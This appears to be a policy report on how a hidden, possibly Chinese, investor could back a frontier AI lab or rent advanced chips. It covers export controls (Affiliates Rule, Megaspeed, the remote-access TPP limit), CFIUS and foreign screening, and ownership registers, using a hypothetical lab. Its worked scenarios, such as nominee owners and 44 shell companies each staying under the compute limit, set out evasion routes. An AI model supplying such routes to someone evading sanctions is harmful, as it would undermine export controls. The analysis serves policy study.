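The Affiliates Rule was in force from 29 September to 10 November 2025. The United States then suspended it for a year, and in return China suspended new export controls on rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the trade truce between the two countries is also due to end. BIS had announced no further change by early December, and the rule will return automatically unless BIS acts.

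According to the National Law Review, the rule is likely to remain a bargaining tool, so the US government could extend the suspension again or end it abruptly. Exporters therefore have to prepare for the rule even though it may stay suspended, because tracing the owners of several thousand customers could take too long to start after an announcement.

Lawyers disagree about what exporters must do while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty under Red Flag 29 still applies. But BIS's original suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) covered "all changes" that the rule had made, including Red Flag 29. The notice is the better authority. The disagreement matters little in practice, because older guidance already tells exporters to investigate warning signs.

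The Treasury's 50% rule remains in force throughout, but it applies to people and companies whose property the Treasury has blocked. L is only on the Entity List, so the Treasury's rule does not cover F or V.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, is the most prominent case of a chip buyer with disputed ties to China. It began in 2023 as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese computer-games company. In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. That figure may be too low, because a headline on The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* connects a former Megaspeed executive to "$7 Billion-Plus" in Nvidia chip sales to China.

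Megaspeed's ownership mattered even without the Affiliates Rule. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world for a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. An independent Singaporean company could generally buy the chips without a licence, but a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary could not. A spin-off can make such a subsidiary independent on paper while the same people go on running it. It remains unclear whether this happened at Megaspeed.

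The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip smuggling, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia added Megaspeed to a list of companies it refuses to supply. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, which the two departments announced on 17 November 2026, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

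On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not claim they had done so. The law doesn't require BIS to prove diversion before listing a company. The listing gives "7Road International" as another name for Megaspeed's Singaporean and Thai companies. This fits earlier reporting on Megaspeed's origins but doesn't establish who owns it now.

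Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. US officials also suspect a former executive of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. NPR could not verify the claims, and Megaspeed says she left in 2025. Even if the suspicion is correct, checking the company's shareholders might not have revealed the connection, because an executive can influence a company without owning any of it.

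Experts disagree about how much the listing achieves. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council under President Biden, noticed that BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends the restrictions to many foreign-made products that depend on American technology. McGuire argued that without it the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

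BIS rejected this reading. Its spokesman, Thomas Wackman, said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS appears to have the stronger argument for the most powerful chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate rule already brings advanced chips under US jurisdiction wherever they are made. The omission could still matter for weaker chips outside that rule.

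The case shows the weakness of listing companies one by one. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed it, and during that time another supplier relying on the Entity List would have found no warning there. BIS then had to name all seven companies. If Megaspeed sets up an eighth, the Entity List restrictions won't automatically cover it until the Affiliates Rule returns, and then only if listed companies own at least half of it. The rule would have covered Megaspeed itself only if its owners were on the list, and coming from a Chinese firm wouldn't have been enough.

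### The remote-access rule

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them. It sends data and programs to a data centre abroad, where they run on chips that never enter China, and gets the results back over the internet.

This trade grew as the United States tightened its chip controls in the early 2020s. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Many of the new data centres served customers in China, apparently lawfully. Some of the chips were probably also smuggled there, though a company that can rent chips has less reason to smuggle them.

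BIS restricted the practice in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, such as China or Russia. The limit applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. BIS counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites.

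A data centre that already has its chips may need a licence if it starts to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, if the supplier reports it.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, but their suppliers must file monthly reports identifying the ultimate parents of everyone involved, according to the National Law Review (2026). The example lab would qualify for the exemption if it built a data centre in Malaysia, because L's indirect 1.89% interest wouldn't make L its parent.

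### Who owns the data centre's customers?

Under the remote-access rule, the location of a customer's ultimate parent matters as well as the customer's own address. Suppose L is based in China and V, a Cayman Islands company, rents chips in a Malaysian data centre. If L counts as V's ultimate parent, the computing power that V rents counts towards the limit. This would be true even if L had never appeared on any list, because the test depends on where L is based. The Affiliates Rule would instead depend on L being on the Entity List.

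Renting through an independent customer does not avoid the rule either. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A wholly Singaporean firm could therefore trigger the licence requirement if it did the training for L.

Chip suppliers have to get information about the checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers. These checks should cover whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control a customer, directly or indirectly. Holland & Knight read this as requiring exporters to consider control as well as ownership when they look for an ultimate parent. That could cover a company that L runs with a 20% stake, which the Affiliates Rule would not. It also makes it less certain which companies are covered,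 because control is harder to measure than a percentage stake.

If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. This can make secrecy a disadvantage for V. The manager can refuse to tell the example lab who owns F, and V still keeps its shares. But if a data centre can't find out who owns F, its supplier may withhold the chips, so the data centre has good reason to turn V away.

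L could still lie convincingly by putting a nominee's name on the documents of a new company in Singapore, and the data centre might accept them in good faith. The supplier would then have to judge how thoroughly the data centre had investigated a customer the supplier had never met.

### Does BIS have the power to restrict rented computing?

The main legal objection to the new rule is that it conflicts with BIS's older advice on remote use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier statement that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", and questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. BIS issued the rule although the Remote Access Security Act, a bill it had supported in Congress, had not become law.

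BIS can reply that it is regulating the chips. Export controls have long restricted otherwise lawful sales because of what the buyer plans to do, and a supplier that ships chips to Malaysia is plainly exporting something. This reply is weaker when a data centre bought its chips before the rule and has merely taken on a new customer, because that customer receives only a service that BIS did not previously regulate.

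BIS also claims that some of these arrangements were already illegal. In its view, the October 2023 requirement covered chips in foreign data centres if a Chinese company bought them indirectly or used more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing and companies had reason to rely on the earlier advice.

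### How much can a customer compute below the limit?

BIS calculates TPP, a measure of a chip's speed, by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16 = 15,824. At that speed, 12 million TPP corresponds to about 758 chips. TechCrunch arrived at about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

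To estimate what 750 chips could do in 90 days, we assume that:

- all of them work on one training run without interruption;
- they use 16-bit numbers;
- they achieve 40% of their maximum speed, which is typical for large training runs because chips spend time waiting for data.

Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the total is:

750 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

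This is about 2.3% of the 10^26 operations at which a company becomes a frontier developer under the New York and California acts. At the same speed, the chips would take almost 11 years to reach 10^26. 8-bit numbers could roughly double the speed, but the customer would still need more than five years. Newer chips would make little difference, because the limit is on computing power, not the number of chips.

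The limit is low for a single customer, but it isn't trivial. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on similar chips. At that rate, 750 chips could do the same work in about five months. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and notes that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power in a small order without a licence.

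Now suppose L sets up 44 companies with different names and nominee owners. Each rents 750 chips, just below the limit. Together they have 33,000 chips, which could perform about 10^26 operations in 90 days.

Chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, so 44 groups in separate data centres would train it much less efficiently than one large group. They would be more useful for tasks that can run separately, such as testing research ideas or producing training data. If all 44 companies rented from the same data centre, L might be able to connect the chips, though the operator would probably notice.

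Law firms describe the limit differently. Katten advises data centres to count computing power for each group of related customers, while Holland & Knight describes a total for all customers from the restricted countries. Holland & Knight's reading would stop 44 openly Chinese companies from renting 750 chips each at the same site. Neither reading would stop L if the operator believed that all 44 companies belonged to people in Singapore, because none of their computing power would count towards the limit.

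The operator therefore has to add up computing power by beneficial owner, or at least by ultimate parent, instead of by the name on each contract. Even that would fail if L used 44 unconnected data centres, because each operator would see one small customer and the rule does not appear to create a shared record of their combined use.

### Know-your-customer checks for computing power

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (October 2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require such checks. They borrowed the idea from banks, which must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity. Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power would verify the identities of customers who might be training frontier models, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government.

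Egan and Heim argued that controlling access through cloud providers could be more precise than restricting chip sales. A government can't easily recall an exported chip, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer immediately. The provider can also allow small amounts of computing while restricting large ones. Their proposed threshold would change over time so that the scheme keeps covering the most advanced work without burdening ordinary customers.

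Egan and Heim's proposal depended on finding out who owned the customers. They expected providers to use a new US register of beneficial owners in their checks, which the Treasury was about to open. The Treasury has since exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the register. A provider that wanted to know who owned a new Delaware company would now have to rely mainly on the customer's own documents.

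BIS proposed a similar rule for American cloud companies in January 2024. It would have required them and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, meaning anyone who held at least 25% or had substantial control. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting requirement on President Biden's AI order of October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have finished the rule.

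The checks would have applied only to foreign customers, so L could have tried to rent through an American company it secretly controlled. L could also have split the shares among nominees to stay below the 25% threshold, though this would have failed if the provider discovered who was in control. Checks also cost money and require customers to hand over private information, which might drive some of them to providers in countries with looser rules.

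The remote-access rule revives part of the idea, but only for data centres abroad. WilmerHale describes the licence requirement as applying to chips that go to a foreign country, so it doesn't seem to cover chips that stay in the United States. If V rented 5,000 chips in Malaysia, the data centre and its supplier would need to find out who owned V. A provider renting V the same chips in Virginia would have to avoid customers under Treasury sanctions, but no general US rule would require it to look for L.

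## Can foreign-investment screening find a hidden investor?

Foreign-investment screening applies to share purchases, which export controls don't cover. The screening government can question the investor, who may lose the deal by refusing to answer. US officials could learn about L this way, but whether they can review V's stake in the example lab depends on the rights that come with the shares.

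### What CFIUS can review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign investments for risks to national security. The Treasury chairs it, and the other members include the departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Justice. CFIUS can clear a deal, negotiate conditions on it, or refer it to the president, who can block it or order the investor to sell.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review any deal that gives a foreign person control of a US business, under its main regulations, Part 800 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as whether to sell the company. An investor can have control with less than half of the votes, but a purely passive stake of 10% or less doesn't count.

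CFIUS can also review a smaller stake, called a **covered investment**, in a business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The stake must give the foreign investor at least one of three rights, which appear in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*:

- access to important technical information that the business has not made public;
- a board seat, an observer seat or the right to nominate a director;
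- involvement, other than by voting shares, in decisions about the business's critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

A covered investment has no minimum size. CFIUS can review a 0.1% stake that comes with an observer seat, but generally not a passive 9% stake that carries no such rights. The investment can also be indirect, so CFIUS can review one made through a chain of companies. Some investors from close allies, such as Britain and Canada, are exempt.

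The definition of "critical technology", which CFIUS reprints in its annual report to Congress for 2025, relies mostly on export-control lists. It includes weapons, nuclear equipment and items that BIS controls for reasons such as regional stability, but not EAR99 items. A laboratory that only trains AI models may therefore fall outside it. The example lab meets the definition because it also designs its own advanced AI chip.

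BIS probably also narrowed investment screening when it removed entry 4E091, its unenforced control on model weights, in November 2026. While the entry was on the control list, the developer of a very large closed model could arguably have counted as a critical-technology business. Critical technologies also include emerging technologies controlled under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which was one of the legal grounds for the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may therefore have been critical technologies for 18 days.

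### Limited partners and mandatory filings

Many American venture-capital funds have foreign limited partners, and the regulations mostly do not cover those partners' investments through the funds. *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), even allows a foreign limited partner to sit on a fund's advisory board without its indirect stake becoming a covered investment. This applies only if the fund's general partner is not a foreign person and is the fund's sole manager. The limited partner also must not control the fund's decisions, be able to dismiss the general partner by itself or receive any of the three rights.

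L probably couldn't use this exception, because F is a foreign fund and its manager is probably foreign too. But L would need the exception only if it received one of the three rights.

Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. Investors and companies file because clearance normally protects a deal from later review, unless they misled CFIUS or broke its conditions. In 2025, CFIUS assessed 140 short filings, called declarations, of which 51 were mandatory, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report To Congress, CY 2025*.

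The parties must file if a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the votes in an investor and that investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a technology, infrastructure or data business. If the investor is a fund run by a general partner, only the state's interest in the general partner counts. A foreign state could therefore supply nearly all of a fund's money without triggering this requirement.

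The other requirement, in the eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, concerns critical technology. The parties to a control transaction or covered investment must file if exporting the business's technology to the investor, or to anyone with at least 25% of the votes in the investor, would require a licence. In one of the regulation's examples, a company from Country F buys an American manufacturer whose technology can go to Country F without a licence. The parties must still file because a citizen of Country G owns 25% of the buyer, and exporting the technology to Country G requires a licence. They must file at least 30 days before completing the deal.

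### V's stake, with and without special rights

Suppose first that V's 4.5% stake gives it none of the three rights. V also has too few votes to control the lab, so CFIUS cannot normally review the purchase. This would be true even if officials knew about L, because CFIUS's jurisdiction depends on what the investor can do at the lab, not on how dangerous the investor seems. The Chinese clients who bought into xAI and SpaceX through a Cayman Islands company may have been outside that jurisdiction for the same reason.

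The one exception is that, since 2018, CFIUS has also had jurisdiction over deals structured to evade its review, according to the 2020 regulations on GovInfo. But a passive stake needs no review, so to use this power officials would have to show that the passive terms were a sham.

If the lab gives V an observer seat, or lets V's organiser read its unpublished chip designs, V's stake becomes a covered investment, even though V owns no more of the lab than before. In a similar example in the regulation, a foreign company buys 4% of an American manufacturer and gets the right to observe its board meetings.

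Whether V and the lab must file now depends on L. If voting rights follow ownership, L controls F, which controls V, so L is above the 25% threshold and the parties must treat it as if it were the end user of the lab's chip technology. Because L is on the Entity List, a licence would presumably be required, which would make the filing mandatory. V's organiser therefore has to find out from F's manager who owns F, and tell the lab, before the deal closes. The lab shares the duty to file but cannot check what it is told.

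If L is only a limited partner in F, without votes, the 25% test applies to F's general partner instead, so L no longer triggers a mandatory filing even though it supplied $378 million of V's money. L would trigger one if it received the lab's technical information. In another of the regulation's examples, a fund's investment needs no mandatory filing, but the stake of a limited partner who gains access to technical information does.

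| V's 4.5% stake | Can CFIUS review it? | Does L make a filing mandatory? | Who has to know about L? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rights | No, unless the deal is designed to evade review | No | Nobody |
| Observer seat or technical information, and L controls F and V | Yes | Probably | F's manager, V's organiser and the lab |
| The same rights, but L is a limited partner without votes | Yes | Only if L also gets technical information | Nobody, unless CFIUS asks or L gets the information |

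A cautious lab could avoid a review by refusing to give V any special rights. That would also keep L away from the technology, which is the main thing CFIUS would want, but the government would not learn that L owns part of the lab.

### What CFIUS can ask an investor

When CFIUS reviews a deal, it can demand much more information than the lab can. A full filing, called a notice, must trace the investor's ownership up to its ultimate parent and include personal details of the directors, the senior officers, and any individual who owns at least 5% of the investor or the ultimate parent. CFIUS said in 2023 guidance that it may ask about every foreign investor involved in a deal, including limited partners, even if a fund has promised them confidentiality.

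CFIUS can also issue subpoenas, although F's manager could ignore one if he and his records are abroad. CFIUS could then refuse to clear the deal or recommend that the president order V to sell its shares, so V's organiser has a strong reason to press F for an answer.

Since December 2024, the maximum fine for a material misstatement or omission has been $5 million, up from $250,000. This maximum also applies to false answers about deals that nobody has filed with CFIUS. For a missed mandatory filing, the maximum is $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater, so V could in theory be fined $900 million. In practice, fines are rare. CFIUS formally found two missed mandatory filings in 2025, and Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* notes that CFIUS reported no other enforcement actions or penalties.

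If V's organiser unknowingly repeats to CFIUS a lie told by F's manager, CFIUS can still reopen the deal once it discovers the misstatement. But until then, CFIUS may believe it has reviewed the real investor.

### Finding deals that nobody filed

CFIUS can review a deal that the parties did not file at any time, before or after it closes, according to Mondaq's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program*. Officials look for such deals in news reports, commercial databases, classified intelligence, public tips and referrals from other agencies. If a deal looks important, they question the parties and may ask them to file. If the parties refuse, any CFIUS agency can start a review itself.

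| Unfiled deals | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential deals identified | Thousands | Thousands |
| Investigated further | 98 | 90 |
| Official inquiries opened | 76 | 62 |
| Filings requested | 12 | 9 |

Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) suggests that the long government shutdown in late 2025 probably explains the fall in inquiries. In both years, CFIUS requested a filing in roughly one of every six or seven inquiries, which suggests that most of the deals it asked about were harmless or outside its jurisdiction. The figures don't show how many deals CFIUS never noticed, or whether any it found had a hidden investor.

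A deal can be public even if the parties don't file it for government review. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video displays that it had bought in 2020. The order came five years after the purchase, even though the buyer was openly Chinese. A small stake held through several companies would be harder to notice.

A commercial database might record the lab's funding round and perhaps V's part in it, but probably not L. Officials would be more likely to learn about L from an intelligence report or a tip from someone at F. Vehicles like V also seem to be rare in CFIUS's caseload. Of the 166 transactions involving critical-technology companies that it reviewed in 2025, only one had an acquirer from the Cayman Islands. This doesn't prove that Cayman vehicles are escaping review, because many have no special rights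 and CFIUS may record others under a different country.

The best-known AI cases involve chip start-ups and openly named investors. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had made Prosperity7, a fund backed by the Saudi oil company Aramco, sell its shares in Rain AI. Cerebras, another American chip company, delayed its stock-market listing while CFIUS examined an investment by the Emirati company G42. Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment. No public case involves a concealed investor in a frontier laboratory. But the law normally requires CFIUS to keep even the existence of a filing confidential, so such a case might never become public.

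### A fast track for familiar investors

The Trump administration wants quicker reviews for investors from friendly countries. In 2025 the Treasury began piloting the Known Investor Program, in which foreign investors give CFIUS detailed information before they have a deal to file. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, reported that the full programme should open in early 2027.

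Mondaq's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program And Requests Public Input* (2026) describes the proposed conditions for joining the program. An applicant must have filed at least three deals in the previous three years and expect to file another within a year. It must also provide information about the limited partners in its funds and show a "verifiable distance" from China and other adversary countries. Companies on the Entity List cannot join.

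V has no filing history and would not qualify. But the programme would give large foreign funds a commercial reason to tell the government who their limited partners are, which few other US rules do. However, officials may then examine an approved fund less carefully and miss a new limited partner who is acting for someone else. The Treasury says it will still review each deal individually and does not guarantee approval to members.

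### Britain's 25% threshold

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, so an investor can't avoid it by hiding its nationality. A buyer must notify the government when its stake in a company in AI or one of 16 other sensitive sectors passes 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%. A deal completed without the necessary approval is void, according to Gowling WLG's *UK National Security And Investment Act Reforms* (2026).

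In March 2026 the government announced that it would narrow the AI category. Companies using "off-the-shelf" AI will no longer fall within it, but the old rules apply until new legislation is in force, according to the Cabinet Office's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined*. The new category will cover companies that create or modify AI systems and add some higher-risk development and evaluation work, according to Mondaq's *Reform Of The UK NSI Act*. A frontier laboratory would therefore stay in the category. Unlike the American definition of critical technology, the British category doesn't depend on whether an export-control list covers the laboratory's models.

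If the example lab were British, though, V wouldn't have to notify anyone about its 4.5% stake, even with an observer seat. At the lab's current valuation, an investor could buy almost $5 billion of shares before reaching the notification threshold. The government can examine a smaller stake if officials notice it and the buyer gains material influence over the company's policy, but generally only within five years of the purchase.

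The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) reports that the government cleared 95.6% of the notifications it reviewed without further action. Most notified deals are evidently not a concern, which supports narrowing that category. The figure doesn't cover investors who stayed below the notification threshold.

### The European Union's new rules

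EU countries run their own screening systems and until now could decide which sectors to cover. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), which entered into force in July 2026, sets common minimum rules. They apply from 17 January 2028, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026).

Every EU country will have to require approval before a foreign investor acquires a company that produces, researches or develops the AI technologies listed in the regulation. Baker McKenzie's *European Union Council Backs Major Reform of Investment Screening* (2026) lists semiconductors and quantum technology alongside AI. A laboratory without a product could be covered because the requirement includes companies that only do research. But JD Supra's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, written before publication of the final text, describes the AI category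 as general-purpose AI relevant to space or defence. A laboratory and its investors might dispute whether its models meet that description.

The regulation also covers investments by EU companies that someone outside the EU ultimately controls, as Weil's *Tighter Borders, Higher Stakes* explains. If L controlled a company in Luxembourg and used it to buy a laboratory in France, the purchase would count as foreign, but the French authorities would still have to discover who controlled the Luxembourg company. A passive 4.5% stake would probably fall outside the common rules, which mainly cover investors who can take part in running a company.

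EU countries will also need powers to examine deals that nobody notified. Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* gives the period for doing so as 15 months to five years after completion, depending on the country and the case. A time limit gives businesses certainty, but it also lets an owner avoid this review by staying hidden until the limit passes. In the United States, CFIUS could still act if it discovered L after ten years, provided V's stake was within its jurisdiction.

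### American money in foreign laboratories

US rules on outbound investment cover American money going abroad, so they would not help anyone find L. Since January 2025, Americans have had to report some investments in Chinese AI and semiconductor companies and avoid others. The purpose is to stop American money and expertise from helping China's armed forces and surveillance agencies. The government received about 100 reports in the first 21 months, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That document proposes new rules under a law Congress passed in December 2025, with comments due by 7 December 2026. Under the outbound rules, the investor has to work out whether the company receiving the money is Chinese and what it does, whereas CFIUS has to work out who is investing in an American company. The outbound rules could apply to a hidden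 American backer of a Chinese laboratory, who would break the law by making a prohibited investment or failing to report one that required notice. But they don't require the example lab to ask where V's money came from.

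## Which laws make an AI developer name its owners?

Investment screening examines one deal at a time, while an ownership register requires every company it covers to report its owners, whether or not officials doubt a particular investor. The United States set up a register for companies in general and then exempted almost all of them. New York is starting a much narrower one for AI, and from 1 January 2027 the largest private developers must tell the state who owns 5% or more of them. The example lab would not have to name L under either law.

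### The Corporate Transparency Act

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make it harder for criminals to hide behind shell companies, which exist only on paper. The Act requires the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, to keep a register of beneficial owners, defined as individuals who own or control at least 25% of a company or otherwise have substantial control over it. Law-enforcement agencies can consult the register, but the public can't.

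The Act exempts 23 kinds of organisation, many of which already report to another regulator. One exemption covers large operating companies, defined as those with a US office, more than 20 full-time employees and more than $5 million a year in gross receipts. A laboratory with no revenue does not qualify, however much its investors have put in. Under the rules FinCEN issued in 2022, the example lab would therefore have had to report its chief executive, who has substantial control, and any founder with at least a quarter of the shares. It would not have had to report anyone behind V, because V's stake is only 4.5% and does not give it substantial control.

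Now the lab doesn't have to report anyone. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, saying it wanted to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses. Foreign companies must still report if they register to do business in a US state, but they can leave out owners who are US persons. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) cites FinCEN's estimates that about 32.6 million companies had to report under the old rules and about 20,000 under the new ones.

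FinCEN made the change through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It promised a final version by the end of 2025 but missed that date, according to Mondaq's *New York LLC Transparency Act Reporting Limited to Non-US LLCs*. GAO still described the rule as interim in May 2026. A federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025, reversing a 2024 ruling that it was unconstitutional. That judgment did not bring the reports back, because the Act allows the Treasury to exempt more companies. To do so, the Treasury must find that their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to investigators.

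The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. GAO points out that foreigners can generally form and own American companies in the same way as residents. L could therefore set up a company in Delaware, buy shares in the lab through it and report nothing to FinCEN. V is a Cayman Islands company, but holding shares doesn't normally count as doing business in a state, so V probably wouldn't have to report either.

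GAO recommended that the Treasury identify ways to address the exemption's risks and give Congress and law enforcement useful information about them, but the Treasury disagreed. GAO's evidence consists mainly of individual crimes committed through shell companies, and GAO doesn't estimate how common these crimes are or how many the register would have exposed. The Treasury's concern about paperwork is reasonable for a family business with one owner, but much less persuasive for an AI laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and already pays lawyers to track its shareholders.

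State registers add little information about owners. Delaware, where many start-ups incorporate, asks a corporation about its directors or officers, not its shareholders. GAO identified only three states and Washington, D.C., that ask for shareholder information in companies' regular reports. Alaska, which has one of the stricter rules, asks corporations to name anyone who owns at least 5% of their shares.

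New York began collecting information on the beneficial owners of limited liability companies (LLCs) in January 2026. State officials told GAO that the information would help them identify problem landlords, tax evaders and employers who withhold wages. But the state's law uses the federal definition of a reporting company, so FinCEN's exemption narrowed it too, and only LLCs formed outside the United States now have to report.

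### Public access in Britain and the European Union

In Britain, anyone can look up a company's main owners online for free. Since 2016, British companies have had to report their "people with significant control" to Companies House, the national company registry. These are generally people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint most of the board, or otherwise have significant influence over the company.

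If the example lab were British, V's stake would be too small to require disclosure. If V held 30%, British rules would treat L as holding the full 30%, because they trace holdings through a chain of majority stakes, and L owns 60% of F, which owns 70% of V. Since L is a foreign company, the lab would generally have to look past it and name anyone who held a majority of L.

The European Union also uses a 25% threshold. Under EU rules that apply from July 2027, a company first multiplies the percentages along the chain, so L's interest through the 30% stake would be only 12.6% (0.60 × 0.70 × 30%). But the rules also cover people who control the company that holds the stake, so anyone who controlled L would still count as a beneficial owner.

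Britain and the EU differ mainly in who can see the names. A 2018 EU law required member countries to open their registers to everyone. In November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that requirement in a case from Luxembourg. It held that making owners' details public interfered with their privacy more than the fight against money laundering could justify. Luxembourg and several other countries then closed their registers to the public.

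The court accepted that journalists and anti-corruption groups may have a legitimate interest in the information. A 2024 EU directive gives them a right of access, which countries had until July 2026 to put into national law. A reporter who suspects that a Luxembourg fund is backing an AI laboratory can now apply to see who owns the fund, but a rival founder or one of the laboratory's engineers would find it harder to show a legitimate interest. The authorities keep full access, so the ruling mainly restricts what the public can see.

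### New York's 5% rule for AI developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act deals mostly with safety plans and incident reports, but it also contains an ownership rule. Under Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. A privately held developer must list everyone who "beneficially" owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded developer lists only those who own 50% or more. A private subsidiary of a publicly traded company could fall under both rules, but it would have to list its parent company either way.

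A private developer must also list anyone who held 5% or more in the previous five years, so an investor can't stay off the record by selling shortly before the filing. For example, if Anthropic were still private when it filed at the start of 2027, it would have to list FTX, which held roughly 8% until its bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024.

Developers must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model is transferred to a new owner or the information changes materially. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) gives a change in ownership as an example of a material change. A developer would therefore probably have to file again if a new investor took a 6% stake, but not if the stake were 4%.

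The rule covers few companies. A **frontier developer** is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A **large frontier developer** is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

The example lab has no revenue, so it is probably not a large frontier developer. Most neolabs are likely to be outside the rule for the same reason. Even if the example lab were covered, V's 4.5% would fall just below the 5% line. An earlier version of the Act might have treated neolabs differently. It defined the largest developers by computing power, but the state replaced this with the revenue test to match California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

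However, a hidden owner could change whether the rule applies. The New York State Senate's full text of the Act defines an affiliate as any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. If L secretly controlled the example lab and had $600 million in annual revenue, the lab could be a large frontier developer despite having no sales. But neither the lab nor the state would know that the lab had to file unless they had identified L.

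The 5% threshold is lower than the 25% in most general registers, but it can still leave out large investments. At OpenAI's valuation of $1.3 trillion, an investor could hold almost $65 billion of shares without appearing in the filing. Greenoaks led Safe Superintelligence's 2025 round with $500 million, which bought only about 1.6% of the company.

### Who counts as an owner in New York?

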